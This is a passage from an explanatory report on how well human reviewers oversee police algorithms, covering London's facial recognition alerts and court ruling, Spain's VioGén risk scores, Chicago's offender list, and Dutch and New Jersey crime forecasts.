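Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed this process first-hand during six of the Met's ten trials, between June 2018 and February 2019, and published their findings in 2019. The figures describe an earlier period, when the software was much less accurate, but they remain unusual because they include the alerts that staff rejected.

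The researchers could analyse 42 alerts. Operators dismissed 16 of them and judged the other 26 credible. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the remaining 22. Fourteen of the people stopped had been misidentified, and only eight were the person on the watchlist.

If all 16 dismissed alerts were wrong, operators caught 16 of at least 30 wrong alerts, an error detection rate of at most 53%. The true rate may be lower, because nobody identified the people operators let pass, and some may have been on the watchlist.

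Officers in the street sometimes stopped people before the operators had finished assessing the alert, so the operators' judgment came too late to prevent those stops. Murray criticised the legal basis for the trials as well as the speed of the stops. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report raises human rights concerns over London Metropolitan police trial* quotes him as saying that the legal basis was "unclear".

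Accuracy has since improved a great deal. Across all British forces, false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but the reverse has been true every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

### Two false alert rates

The Met's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. The 2026 deployment record lists each operation separately, and the second column of the table gives the total of its entries up to 7 September.

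| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 248 |
| Faces scanned | more than 3 million | about 4.07 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,435 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 13 |
| False alerts per face scanned | about 1 in 300,000 | about 1 in 313,000 |
| False alerts per alert | about 1 in 208 | about 1 in 187 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,266 |

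The Met publishes the rate of false alerts per face scanned, which was about 0.0003% in both periods. This is the chance that the cameras will mistake a passer-by for somebody on the watchlist. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. About 0.5% were, so the officer can expect nearly every alert to be right.

In Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, the cameras scanned an estimated 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The Met recorded a false alert rate of 0.028%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of the alerts officers received, the rate was one in six.

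Let *f* be the number of false alerts per million faces and *t* the number of true ones. Then

share of alerts that are false = *f* ÷ (*f* + *t*)

In the 2026 figures, *f* is about 3 and *t* is about 595. If the same cameras watched a crowd with almost no one from the watchlist in it, *f* would stay about the same and *t* would fall towards zero. Almost every alert would then be wrong, but the rate per face would barely change. A force that reports only the rate per face therefore reveals little about how often its alerts are wrong.

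The low rate of false alerts also makes the reviewer's task harder in one respect, because an officer will seldom see one, and it will probably show a very close lookalike. With about 18,000 entries on each watchlist, scanning four million faces involves more than 70 billion comparisons. Thirteen false alerts in that many comparisons is about one in 5.5 billion, far rarer than the one in a million at the strictest setting that Edakoth and colleagues tested.

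Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are few, but statistical significance also depends on what share of the scanned faces belonged to Black people. If the share was 50% and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If the share was 40%, this would happen about 1% of the time. The Met would have to estimate the racial make-up of the crowds to determine whether the imbalance was significant.

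In the Met's favour, more than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, called it "alarming" that police had scanned more than three million people in a year, and described the prospect of further expansion as "disproportionate and chilling". A lower error rate would not address that objection, which concerns people who are scanned and correctly not flagged.

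### The alerts that officers dismiss

The Met does not publish how many alerts its staff look at and reject. The 2026 record has a column for unconfirmed false alerts, where these rejections would seem to belong, because an officer who lets someone walk on never learns who they were. The entry is zero for all 248 deployments. Staff may never have rejected an alert on sight, or they may have counted rejected alerts as confirmed or left them out. Without the number of rejections, outsiders cannot calculate an override rate or an error detection rate.

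Officers took no action after 885 of the 2,435 alerts (36%), but the "no action" column is a poor measure of error because the Met classes nearly all of these alerts as correct. Some people are on the watchlist because of a court order, and if they are complying with it, the officer may have nothing more to do.

The record also has no column for stops. The annual report does give the outcomes of its ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. Officers therefore caught six of the errors by talking to people and at most four by looking at the pictures, since some of the four people they did not stop may have got away.

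These small numbers show no sign that staff have become better at rejecting wrong matches by eye since 2019, when they caught 53% at best. The two figures don't show that staff have become worse either, because today's wrong matches are probably harder to spot. The big change is in the number of wrong alerts they receive.

The count of false alerts is itself uncertain. The 2026 record lists 38 alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers believed the match but never established who the person was. If all 38 were wrong, the share of alerts that were false would rise from 0.5% to 2.1%, which is still low but about four times the published figure.

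The Met could answer most of these questions by adding a few columns to its data for alerts the operator rejected, alerts the officer rejected, people officers lost, and people they stopped. A blind second check of a sample of the rejected and unconfirmed alerts would then let the Met estimate its officers' skill without relying on those officers' own judgments.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. Facial recognition software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He later said he felt distressed, angry and afraid it would happen again, according to the press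 summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

The police had stopped Thompson while looking for his brother, who, Inforrm reports, was on bail on suspicion of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

A brother is about the hardest case for both the software and the officer. Face recognition programs readily confuse siblings, and an officer comparing the two faces would probably see the same resemblance. More time might have helped a little, but settling the matter required information that didn't come from his face, such as his name, documents or fingerprints.

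The American detectives failed to make this kind of independent check, which here was available within minutes. But it required an innocent man to prove who he was under threat of arrest. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears* describes the stop as prolonged. A force that measures harm only by wrongful arrests would not count his case.

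### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met in court. Carlo said she had begun to avoid protests where police use the cameras. Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

The claimants accepted that police may use live facial recognition in principle, but argued that the Met's policy left officers too free to choose where to use it and whom to look for. The European Convention on Human Rights requires a public authority that interferes with private life, free expression or peaceful assembly to act under rules clear enough for people to foresee how it will use its power. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by Ed Bridges that South Wales Police's rules were too vague about where officers could use the technology and whom they could look for.

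The judges found the Met's policy of September 2024 had fixed those defects. It allows deployments only for crime and missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations such as those at major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It limits who can be on each watchlist. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest.

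To identify hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon in the top quarter for its local command area counts as a hotspot, and the Met also uses "operational experience". In court, the claimants objected that this phrase could cover almost anything. The judges read it as the Met's collective, evidence-based knowledge, applied alongside the data, rather than one officer's hunch.

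That reading is reasonable, but it concerns control by senior officers before the cameras are switched on. The judges were not asked how well officers compare faces, how long they have to do it, or how many wrong alerts they catch. The policy also dates from nearly seven months after Thompson's stop, and the claim did not cover earlier versions. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the human check on each alert works.

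The court did not decide whether the Met's use of the technology is necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. The claimants brought no separate claim under the duty of public bodies to consider equality, so the judges dealt with discrimination only briefly. The judges accepted that the Met might have used one watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a question about how officers applied the policy. They also declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

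Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the judgment an "important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The judgment removes a legal obstacle to expanding the technology's use, but that expansion includes permanent cameras, which the judges left aside.

### Croydon and the railway stations

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored them remotely, without a van in the street. Over 24 operations, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*. The only false alert did not lead to an arrest.

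British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at some of London's busiest railway stations. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, which produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The total later passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no resulting arrests.

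The two trials look equally good when measured by false alerts per face scanned. At the Met's usual rate, the software would produce one or two false alerts among 470,000 faces and about one among 330,000, so neither result is surprising. But the share of alerts that were false differed greatly. The Met's record lists 12 deployments at the Croydon site from January to March 2026, with 161 alerts, one of them false. At the stations in June, there was only one alert, and it was false.

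The lack of correct alerts is unlikely to be bad luck. At the Met's rate, 330,000 faces would have produced nearly 200 correct alerts. The railway police may have used a shorter watchlist or looked for people who seldom pass through those stations. Wanted people may have seen the signs and gone another way, or the software may have missed them. The totals do not show which of these explanations applies, and each would need a different remedy.

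Officers reviewing alerts in Croydon had good reason to expect them to be right, but those at the stations had no record of success to rely on and would have been sensible to treat alerts with suspicion. Officers can't get this background from the software, because a score of 0.64 looks the same in both places.

Remote monitoring also changes the operator's job. An operator in a van can speak to the officers outside and may be able to look at the person directly. An operator in a distant room has only the camera's picture and a radio, and depends more on the officer in the street to notice that the person's height or age doesn't match the watchlist entry. The Croydon results show that this arrangement can produce arrests with few false alerts, but one false alert is too few to show whether remote operators catch errors as often as those on site.

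The Met presents the pilot as a success and plans to install fixed cameras in the West End. More than 60% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports this as a sign that fixed cameras suit high-crime areas. The figure supports the choice of location, which is a separate issue from the review of each match.

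### The regulator's audits and the pause in Essex

As the data protection regulator, the ICO can examine records that police do not publish. It audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO called for clear senior oversight of staff who use the technology and for checks on its accuracy and risk of bias.

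The ICO's findings of November 2026 included undocumented training. Without a record of who has learned what, a senior officer can't tell whether the person comparing the faces is competent, and a court or regulator can't check afterwards. The training may still have been good, but EU law on high-risk AI and the ICO's own guidance on human involvement both treat competence as a condition for real oversight.

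The urgent findings concerned retrospective searches, which attract less public attention than street cameras because nobody sees them happen. A wrong match can lead to an arrest at home, as it did for Alvi Choudhury. The person is not there to show a driving licence when the officer compares the pictures, so perfecting a force's street procedure would not reduce this risk.

The ICO's own account of the audits, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), describes "areas of good practice" and room for improvement. It also mentions that Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the audit, after identifying potential problems with accuracy and bias.

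Essex Police had commissioned tests of its Corsight software. At a threshold of 55, on a different scale from the Met's, the system correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. The 77th and last deployment on the force's list took place on 26 August 2025.

This imbalance differs from the one in the Met's false alerts because the Essex figures measure how often the software recognises people who are on the watchlist. If 100 Black men and 100 white men from the list walked past, police would get alerts for 94 of the Black men and 86 of the white men. They would catch more of the Black men even though every alert was correct.

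No reviewing officer could correct this imbalance, because the officer sees only the alerts, and each of them would pass a careful comparison of the two faces. The imbalance appears only when someone tests the software on people whose identity is known or analyses many results together. Essex found the problem that way and paused its use of the cameras. This oversight of the system as a whole probably did more than any instruction to officers to look harder. The pause came after the 77 deployments, which shows that a force can have doubts about a system while it is in use.

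### The planned statute

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police use of live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, on human rights, equality and data protection law, and on guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for officers in England and Wales. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, criticises the lack of a specific statute and of transparency. She keeps her own record of the Met's deployments and published it as an alternative to the force's annual report.

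The Home Office closed a consultation on new rules in February 2026, and in November the government set out its plan for legislation. As of December 2026, the judgment in Thompson's case and the existing guidance still govern the use of live facial recognition on the street.

A statute could settle the matters that the judges left open, such as fixed cameras and which offences are serious enough to justify a place on a watchlist. It could also set standards for how officers check alerts, which the Met can now change through its own policy at any time without Parliament. UK data protection law already has a test for whether human involvement in an automated decision is meaningful, but it does not require a force to count the alerts that its officers reject. A duty to publish that count and the number of people stopped by mistake would add little work, because officers have to make those decisions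 anyway.

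## Spain's police risk scores for domestic violence

Since July 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén, an Interior Ministry system that estimates the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or ex-partner will attack her again. An officer who doubts a score cannot check it on the spot, as a London officer can check a face match by asking the passer-by for a name, because nobody can know that day whether the man will attack again. By January 2025, police had used VioGén for more than 7.1 million assessments of some 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets the current rules. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own police and do not use the system.

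### From the questionnaire to the level

The officer who takes the woman's report fills in a form that lists risk factors, such as death threats, weapons, extreme jealousy and suicide threats by the man. The 2019 version listed 35 factors, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. The woman never fills in the form herself, and the officer is supposed to check her account against witnesses, documents and police records.

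The software adds up the fixed weights of the factors that are present and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. In the version before 2019, a total above 21.886 meant medium risk and one above 34.715 meant high risk. The developers chose the cut-offs partly to miss few dangerous cases, but also to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the resources for protecting them, so a "low" rating reflects those resources as well as the danger to the woman.

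Each level brings compulsory police measures, on top of those for the levels below.

| Level | Examples of measures | Next reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and work, escorts to court where needed | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
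| Extreme | Constant protection in person until he is no longer an imminent threat | Within 72 hours |

Officers use a second form for these reassessments and return to the first if the man is reported again or breaks a court order. Prosecutors and judges also receive the first result and can consider it when deciding on a restraining order.

### What the officer may change

An officer can raise the risk level but not lower it. The officer may raise it if they think the woman needs better protection because of signs that the form does not capture. At a reassessment, the officer can also consider information from other institutions.

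Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it, which protects a woman from an officer who does not believe her. Every change therefore adds to the police's work. An officer who raises a case to extreme risk, for example, commits colleagues to guarding the woman around the clock.

Officers have more influence than this rule suggests. They decide whether the evidence supports a "yes" to each question, and a different answer can raise or lower the risk level without counting as a change to the result. They can also end direct police monitoring by closing a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another assault are absent.

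*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers VioGén likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, because police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The Act would apply only if VioGén counts as AI, and Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers in Valencia, describe its formulas as classical statistics rather than AI. If the Act does apply, its requirement that overseers be able to override or reverse an output is hard to reconcile with VioGén, which lets them raise the risk level but not lower it.

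### Where the 95% figure comes from

A widely repeated figure is that officers keep the software's risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas lists it among its own findings on its web page *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. But its audit report credits a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes the figure to a 2014 study. Neither gives the years or the number of cases the study covered. The source may be a doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita. A note in *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), an article in the Interior Ministry's journal, mentions that he was writing one in 2013.

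The 95% figure is weak evidence of what officers do now, because it can cover only about the first seven years of VioGén. Officers in the 2014 study must have used a version of the form earlier than 4.0, since the developers collected the data for that version in late 2015. Two more revisions followed, in 2019 and 2025.

Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is different from saying that officers kept 95% of scores. If officers kept 95% of scores, each of them might have raised one score in twenty, or a few might have raised many while the rest raised none. The second pattern would suggest that a woman's protection depended on which officer was on duty.

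### What 95% agreement could mean

If officers could only raise risk levels at that time too, 95% agreement means that they raised 5% of them. Whether that was enough depends on how many levels were too low. If specialists with the whole file would have given 8% of the women a higher level, officers corrected at most five-eighths of the errors, and possibly far fewer.

*AI Risk Ontologies* makes the more serious charge that in most cases officers trusted the score despite warning signs. An agreement rate cannot establish this, because it does not show how often warning signs were present.

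Later assaults look like an obvious way to identify the levels that were too low. But the level also determines how closely police protect the woman, and the protection changes what happens to her. In an invented example, officers raise the level for 50 of 1,000 women whom the software scored as low risk:

| | 50 women whose level officers raised | 950 women whose level they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Would be attacked again with low-level protection | 30% | 10% |
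| Are attacked again, if the extra protection prevents two-thirds of assaults | 10% | 10% |

These officers chose well, since the women whose scores they raised were in three times as much danger as the others. But protection reduced the assaults on those women, so the records show the same rate in both groups, as if the officers had chosen at random. If the protection worked even better, the women with raised scores would be assaulted less often than the others, and the raises would look like false alarms.

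The risk score is hard to check because when a woman rated high-risk is not attacked again, the prediction may have been wrong or police protection may have worked. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group of high-risk women whom police left unprotected. Eticas cites González-Prieto and colleagues, who rule this out on legal, ethical and social grounds.

The Ministry could still test officers' decisions by having a second reviewer blindly assess a random sample of cases, using only what was in each file on the day of the decision. It could also compare officers at the same station who often raise risk levels with those who rarely do. If chance determines which officer takes a report, their cases should be about equally dangerous, and a difference in later assaults would suggest that raising the level had an effect.

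### How well the score predicts

The main studies of VioGén's accuracy come from the people who built it, led by the psychologist Juan José López-Ossorio. For version 4.0, they followed the cases of 3,907 women from late 2015 until the end of April 2016, using 60% of the cases to build the formula and 40% to test it. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by the team found an area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that a woman who is attacked again had a higher score than one who is not. Random scores would give 0.5. The score therefore ranks between one in five and one in three such pairs in the wrong order, so officers have many scores to correct.

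Police records also miss assaults that nobody reports. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that women born abroad were overrepresented at the lowest risk levels. The Ministry explained this by saying that these women report fewer new assaults after the first complaint, and so suffer fewer. But they may suffer as many and go back to the police less often. From 2015 to 2021, relative to population, about five times as many women born abroad as women born in Spain were killed after an earlier complaint. This counts against the idea that women born abroad are safer once they have complained, but it does not prove that the formula scores them too low, since surveys show that they suffer more violence and report it more often in the first place.

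Since 2019, a second calculation has checked for signs of lethal danger and marked some cases as of "special relevance". López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues tested this homicide scale. Its sensitivity, the share of killings it would have flagged, was about 80%, according to Martínez Garay and colleagues. Eticas gives the sensitivity as .084, apparently a misprint for 0.84. The scale's specificity, the share of other cases it left unflagged, was 60%.

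Killings are so rare that, even with these figures, nearly all the women the scale flags would not be killed. López-Ossorio puts the chance that a woman is killed after reporting at about one in 10,000. Among 100,000 women, the scale would flag eight of the ten who would be killed and about 40,000 who would not, so about one in 5,000 flagged women would be killed.

In practice, police flag far fewer cases than the study did. The monthly average in 2024 was 10,956 cases of special relevance, about a tenth of all the cases police were monitoring. This may be because flags lapse as officers reassess cases, or because police use a stricter cut-off than the study did. A stricter cut-off would miss more killings than the study suggests.

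Martínez Garay and colleagues compare the 11,000 flagged cases with the 13 killings that the scale might identify in a year, which is 846 flagged cases for each killing. They conclude that a flag can justify closer police protection, if there are enough officers, but not locking up 846 men to prevent one killing. An officer deciding whether to raise a risk level therefore has a stronger case for relying on the flag than a judge deciding on detention, because raising a level by mistake wastes police time but doesn't deprive anyone of liberty.

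### Killings after a low score

Most women killed by partners or ex-partners in Spain had never reported them. Of the 49 killed in 2022, 20 had a complaint on file, according to the Government Office against Gender Violence. Most of the victims who had reported were rated at the lowest risk levels. In 2014, *El Mundo* published a leaked document from the judiciary's governing council showing that 14 of 15 women killed that year had been rated at those levels.

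The table combines figures from Martínez Garay and colleagues with Eticas' breakdown of the caseload. "Not appreciated", meaning no specific risk found, was the lowest level until 2025. The second column covers 81 of the 94 women killed after a complaint, because the published counts for each level do not add up to 94.

| Level | Women killed, 2007–2016 | Share of cases that ended in a killing, 2013–2015 | Share of active cases, 2021 |
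|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 40 | 0.01% | 45.3% |
| Low | 24 | 0.02% | 41.8% |
| Medium | 13 | 0.05% | 12.0% |
| High | 4 | 0.32% | 0.8% |
| Extreme | 0 | – | 0.02% |

Nearly four in five of these women were at the two lowest risk levels, but so were most women in the system. A woman at the high level was about 32 times as likely to be killed as one at the lowest, even though police protected her more closely. If those rates applied to the 2021 caseload, about 60% of killings would still come from the two lowest levels, so most deaths can occur at low levels even when the score separates dangerous cases from safer ones reasonably well.

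A single case seldom shows whether the officer or the score failed. In February 2018, a psychologist in Castellón whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P. reported threats from her husband. She had recorded him saying he would take away what she loved most. The assessment rated the risk as low. Partly because of that result, a judge refused to stop the husband's visits to the couple's two daughters. Seven months later, the husband killed both girls.

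The published account does not include the answers on the form. If the officer left out the threats, the software calculated the score from incomplete information. If the officer entered them, the formula may have given them too little weight, and the officer could still have raised the risk level. The form also had no separate estimate of the danger to children until the Ministry added one in 2019. Even with an accurate score for the mother, the judge might have learned little about the danger to her daughters.

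The current rules require a central police unit to file a report on every killing or attempted killing, and bar local officers from closing the case afterwards. Investigators could use these reports to establish what the officer knew, what the form recorded and whether the protection arrived. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had refused an outside audit of the algorithm and had not released comprehensive data on its effectiveness.

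### The interview and the workload

Police must finish the first assessment before the woman leaves the station, often soon after an assault. AlgorithmWatch describes a process of at least two hours, with questions about sexual violence and humiliation. Ángeles Carmona, who heads the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, recalled a woman so frightened that she reported only that her husband had taken her car keys. He killed her the next day. A factor that nobody mentions presumably adds nothing to a weighted sum, so a terrified woman who says little can get a low risk score.

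The rules are meant to limit this problem. Officers have up to 72 hours to redo the first assessment with better information, and should leave as few answers as possible marked "not known". Under the guidance, they should use a private room, ask open questions and, where possible, set no time limit.

Many women did not know what their answers were for. Eticas found that only 35% of the women it interviewed knew their risk score, and 80% reported problems with VioGén. One woman said she had not known there was a score, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Ministry dismissed the audit as lacking academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments, according to an *elDiario.es* article in the same database. Thirty-one interviews are too few to measure how often scores are wrong, but the Ministry had refused to give Eticas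 the data for a larger study. Officers must now tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to correct a mistake.

*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reported that police were monitoring about 60,000 cases at a time. By 2024 the total had reached 101,962, up 22.3% in a year, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. If the mix of risk levels was the same as in 2021, the current deadlines would require at least 550,000 reassessments a year, or about 1,500 a day.

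The officer handling the initial investigation makes the first assessment and may not be a specialist. In 2017, the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, had 654 officers in its teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. Under the 2025 rules, both forces are to add the new protocol to their training. Eticas cites a 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza which found that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures. The effect would be unsurprising, since raising the risk level creates more work.

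### Consistency or deference

VioGén's defenders value it because a woman's protection does not depend on which officer she meets. The same answers produce the same risk level in Seville and in a village in Galicia, and her file follows her if she moves. Carmona calls it the best tool available for protecting women's lives. She described a man in Seville who wore an electronic wristband and whom the system had rated high-risk. Police saw the wristband's signal moving quickly towards the victim's home and broke in as he was trying to suffocate her.

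Critics reply that officers let the software decide. Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas cited the 95% figure and said it was "quite clear that human oversight is not working". Some victims' groups say no case should be rated low risk, because reporting a man can itself provoke him.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Protection can be consistent only if officers usually keep the risk level the system assigns, so supporters should expect high agreement. Critics need to show that officers keep the level even when they have good reason to change it, and the 95% agreement rate does not show that. The Ministry has the case files that could settle the question, so it should be responsible for producing the evidence.

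### The 2025 revision

The Ministry announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, after questions about how well the system worked (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new rules took effect on 30 June. Officers can still raise the risk level but not lower it.

Other changes limit how quickly protection can be reduced. When a case of special relevance is at medium or high risk, officers must wait at least seven days before first reassessing it, so that the risk level does not drop sharply while the danger is greatest. If a case has recently been at medium risk or above, they must normally supervise it for at least three months before closing it.

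The revision also abolished the "not appreciated" level. The Ministry acknowledged that some women in that group later suffered serious assaults, which made the label misleading. Women who would have been in that group now start at low. The Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén a 31 10 2025* (2025) already uses the four remaining levels in its figures for October 2025. The 95% figure and the accuracy studies concern earlier versions.

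Removing a level also makes it harder to compare new agreement rates with the old one. An officer who raised a woman's risk rating from "not appreciated" to "low" used to count as overriding the software, but that change is no longer possible. Agreement could therefore rise above 95% without any officer deferring to the software more than before.

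## Crime forecasts and offender lists

VioGén ties each risk level to a fixed set of police measures, but with many other prediction tools the police decide what to do with the output. An area forecast marks places where crime is most likely during a given shift or week. An offender list names people whom a model rates as likely to take part in crime, and some lists also include likely victims.

### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

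In March 2013, Chicago police headquarters sent its district commanders the names of 426 people at high risk from gun violence. The model behind this Strategic Subjects List estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of committing a crime. It counted how often police had arrested that person together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and it also counted links to victims through a shared acquaintance. More links meant a higher estimated risk.

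Headquarters staff vetted the names against police intelligence and left some high scorers off the list. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They found that headquarters gave commanders much less help in using the list and expected them to choose suitable measures themselves. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas. Thirty-three presentations never mentioned the list, and six only acknowledged it. In the other nine, senior officers gave some advice, but the researchers saw no sign that the officers followed it up.

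Most districts told officers to contact the people on the list, either on a schedule or when they came across them. Only one ran a formal prevention programme, in which the commander or a colleague visited people along with someone from a charity that arranges services for former offenders.

Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on few arrests, nine among people on the list and five in the matched group. Extra contact with police did not explain the difference. The Chicago police suggested that officers had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

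If so, officers used a list of likely victims as a list of likely gunmen. Many shooting victims have also committed violence, so the list might have helped identify gunmen, but nobody had tested it for that purpose. It was also poor at predicting victims, since only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on it.

The police replied that the evaluation covered an early version, which had since "evolved greatly" (Fortune, 2016). Later versions covered more people, because the police began scoring everyone they had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the score as an estimate of a person's chance of being either the victim or the offender in a shooting. A score required at least one arrest, which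 could be for a minor offence, so gunshot victims who had never been arrested had none.

Commanders often misunderstood these scores. One estimated that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were. Police records confirmed gang membership for 16.3%. The only training material for commanders described a variable that the model no longer used, and two commanders knew of no formal training. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so a commander could see a high score for someone who had stayed out of trouble for more than two years.

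Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and no supervisor monitored how officers used them. From 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

Chicago's commanders had all the authority they needed, since nobody ordered them to follow a score. But they lacked information about what the score meant and what it was for. An override rate would have been meaningless because the list did not recommend any particular action for a commander to reject.

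### How Dutch intelligence officers replaced the forecasts

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System divides the country into small squares and estimates the chance of burglary, car theft and similar crimes in each for the coming week. It uses three years of crime records and 47 variables, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. Intelligence officers turn its maps into advice for the managers who decide where patrols go. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes 31 months of fieldwork on how these officers did this work.

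At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a document, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times. The managers found the long lists useless. The officers then tried to find out why a square had turned red. The data scientists who built the system showed them the variables, but not which ones had mattered for a given prediction.

The right response depends on why a square is red. One intelligence officer explained that police can patrol a square flagged for past burglaries, but if it is flagged because the residents are wealthy, it makes more sense to warn them to improve their locks. Since the software gave no reasons, the intelligence officers looked for likely ones in police records. They cut the predictions from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects.

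They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. This rule was risky because it removed the most useful forecasts. Last week's reports already show where burglars have just been, so a forecast is most useful when it points somewhere else.

The intelligence officers eventually had a spreadsheet tool built to analyse past crimes. They based their advice on that analysis and sometimes checked afterwards whether the forecasts matched. Managers saw a single slide with a recommendation and no source. They usually followed the recommendation, without knowing that the forecasting software had played little part in it.

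These officers examined the system's predictions, had reasons to doubt them and overrode them with their own choices. But nobody tested whether those choices were better. Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year while the officers were still editing the forecasts, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. The fall could have come from the software, the editing or something else.

The managers were no better able to catch mistakes than before. They now deferred to the intelligence officers instead of the software, and a manager investigating bad advice might have blamed an algorithm that had not produced it.

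### Plainfield's unused forecasts

In Plainfield, New Jersey, police bought area forecasts from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol. It sent about 80 predictions a day, each for one kind of crime in a box roughly 500 feet square during a shift of more than 11 hours. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the crimes reported to police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%.

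That rate makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in those ten months. Even if each had fallen in a different predicted box, only 1.4% of the predictions would have come true. The share of crimes predicted is a fairer measure, and the software predicted 34 of the 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Unreported crimes could not count as matches, so the true figure may differ.

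The forecasts' accuracy made little difference to policing in Plainfield. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," said Captain David Guarino, and officials said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. However, a former sergeant wrote in a testimonial on Geolitica's website that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations. The patrol records support Guarino's account. In ten months, officers visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations at the right time, which the officials attributed to coincidence in a small city.

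In patrol records, an ignored prediction can look exactly like an overridden one. An analyst with only those records would conclude that officers had followed 129 predictions and overridden 23,631. By that method, officers who never open the software would be counted as rejecting nearly all its predictions, right and wrong, and so would have an almost perfect error detection rate without having judged any of them.

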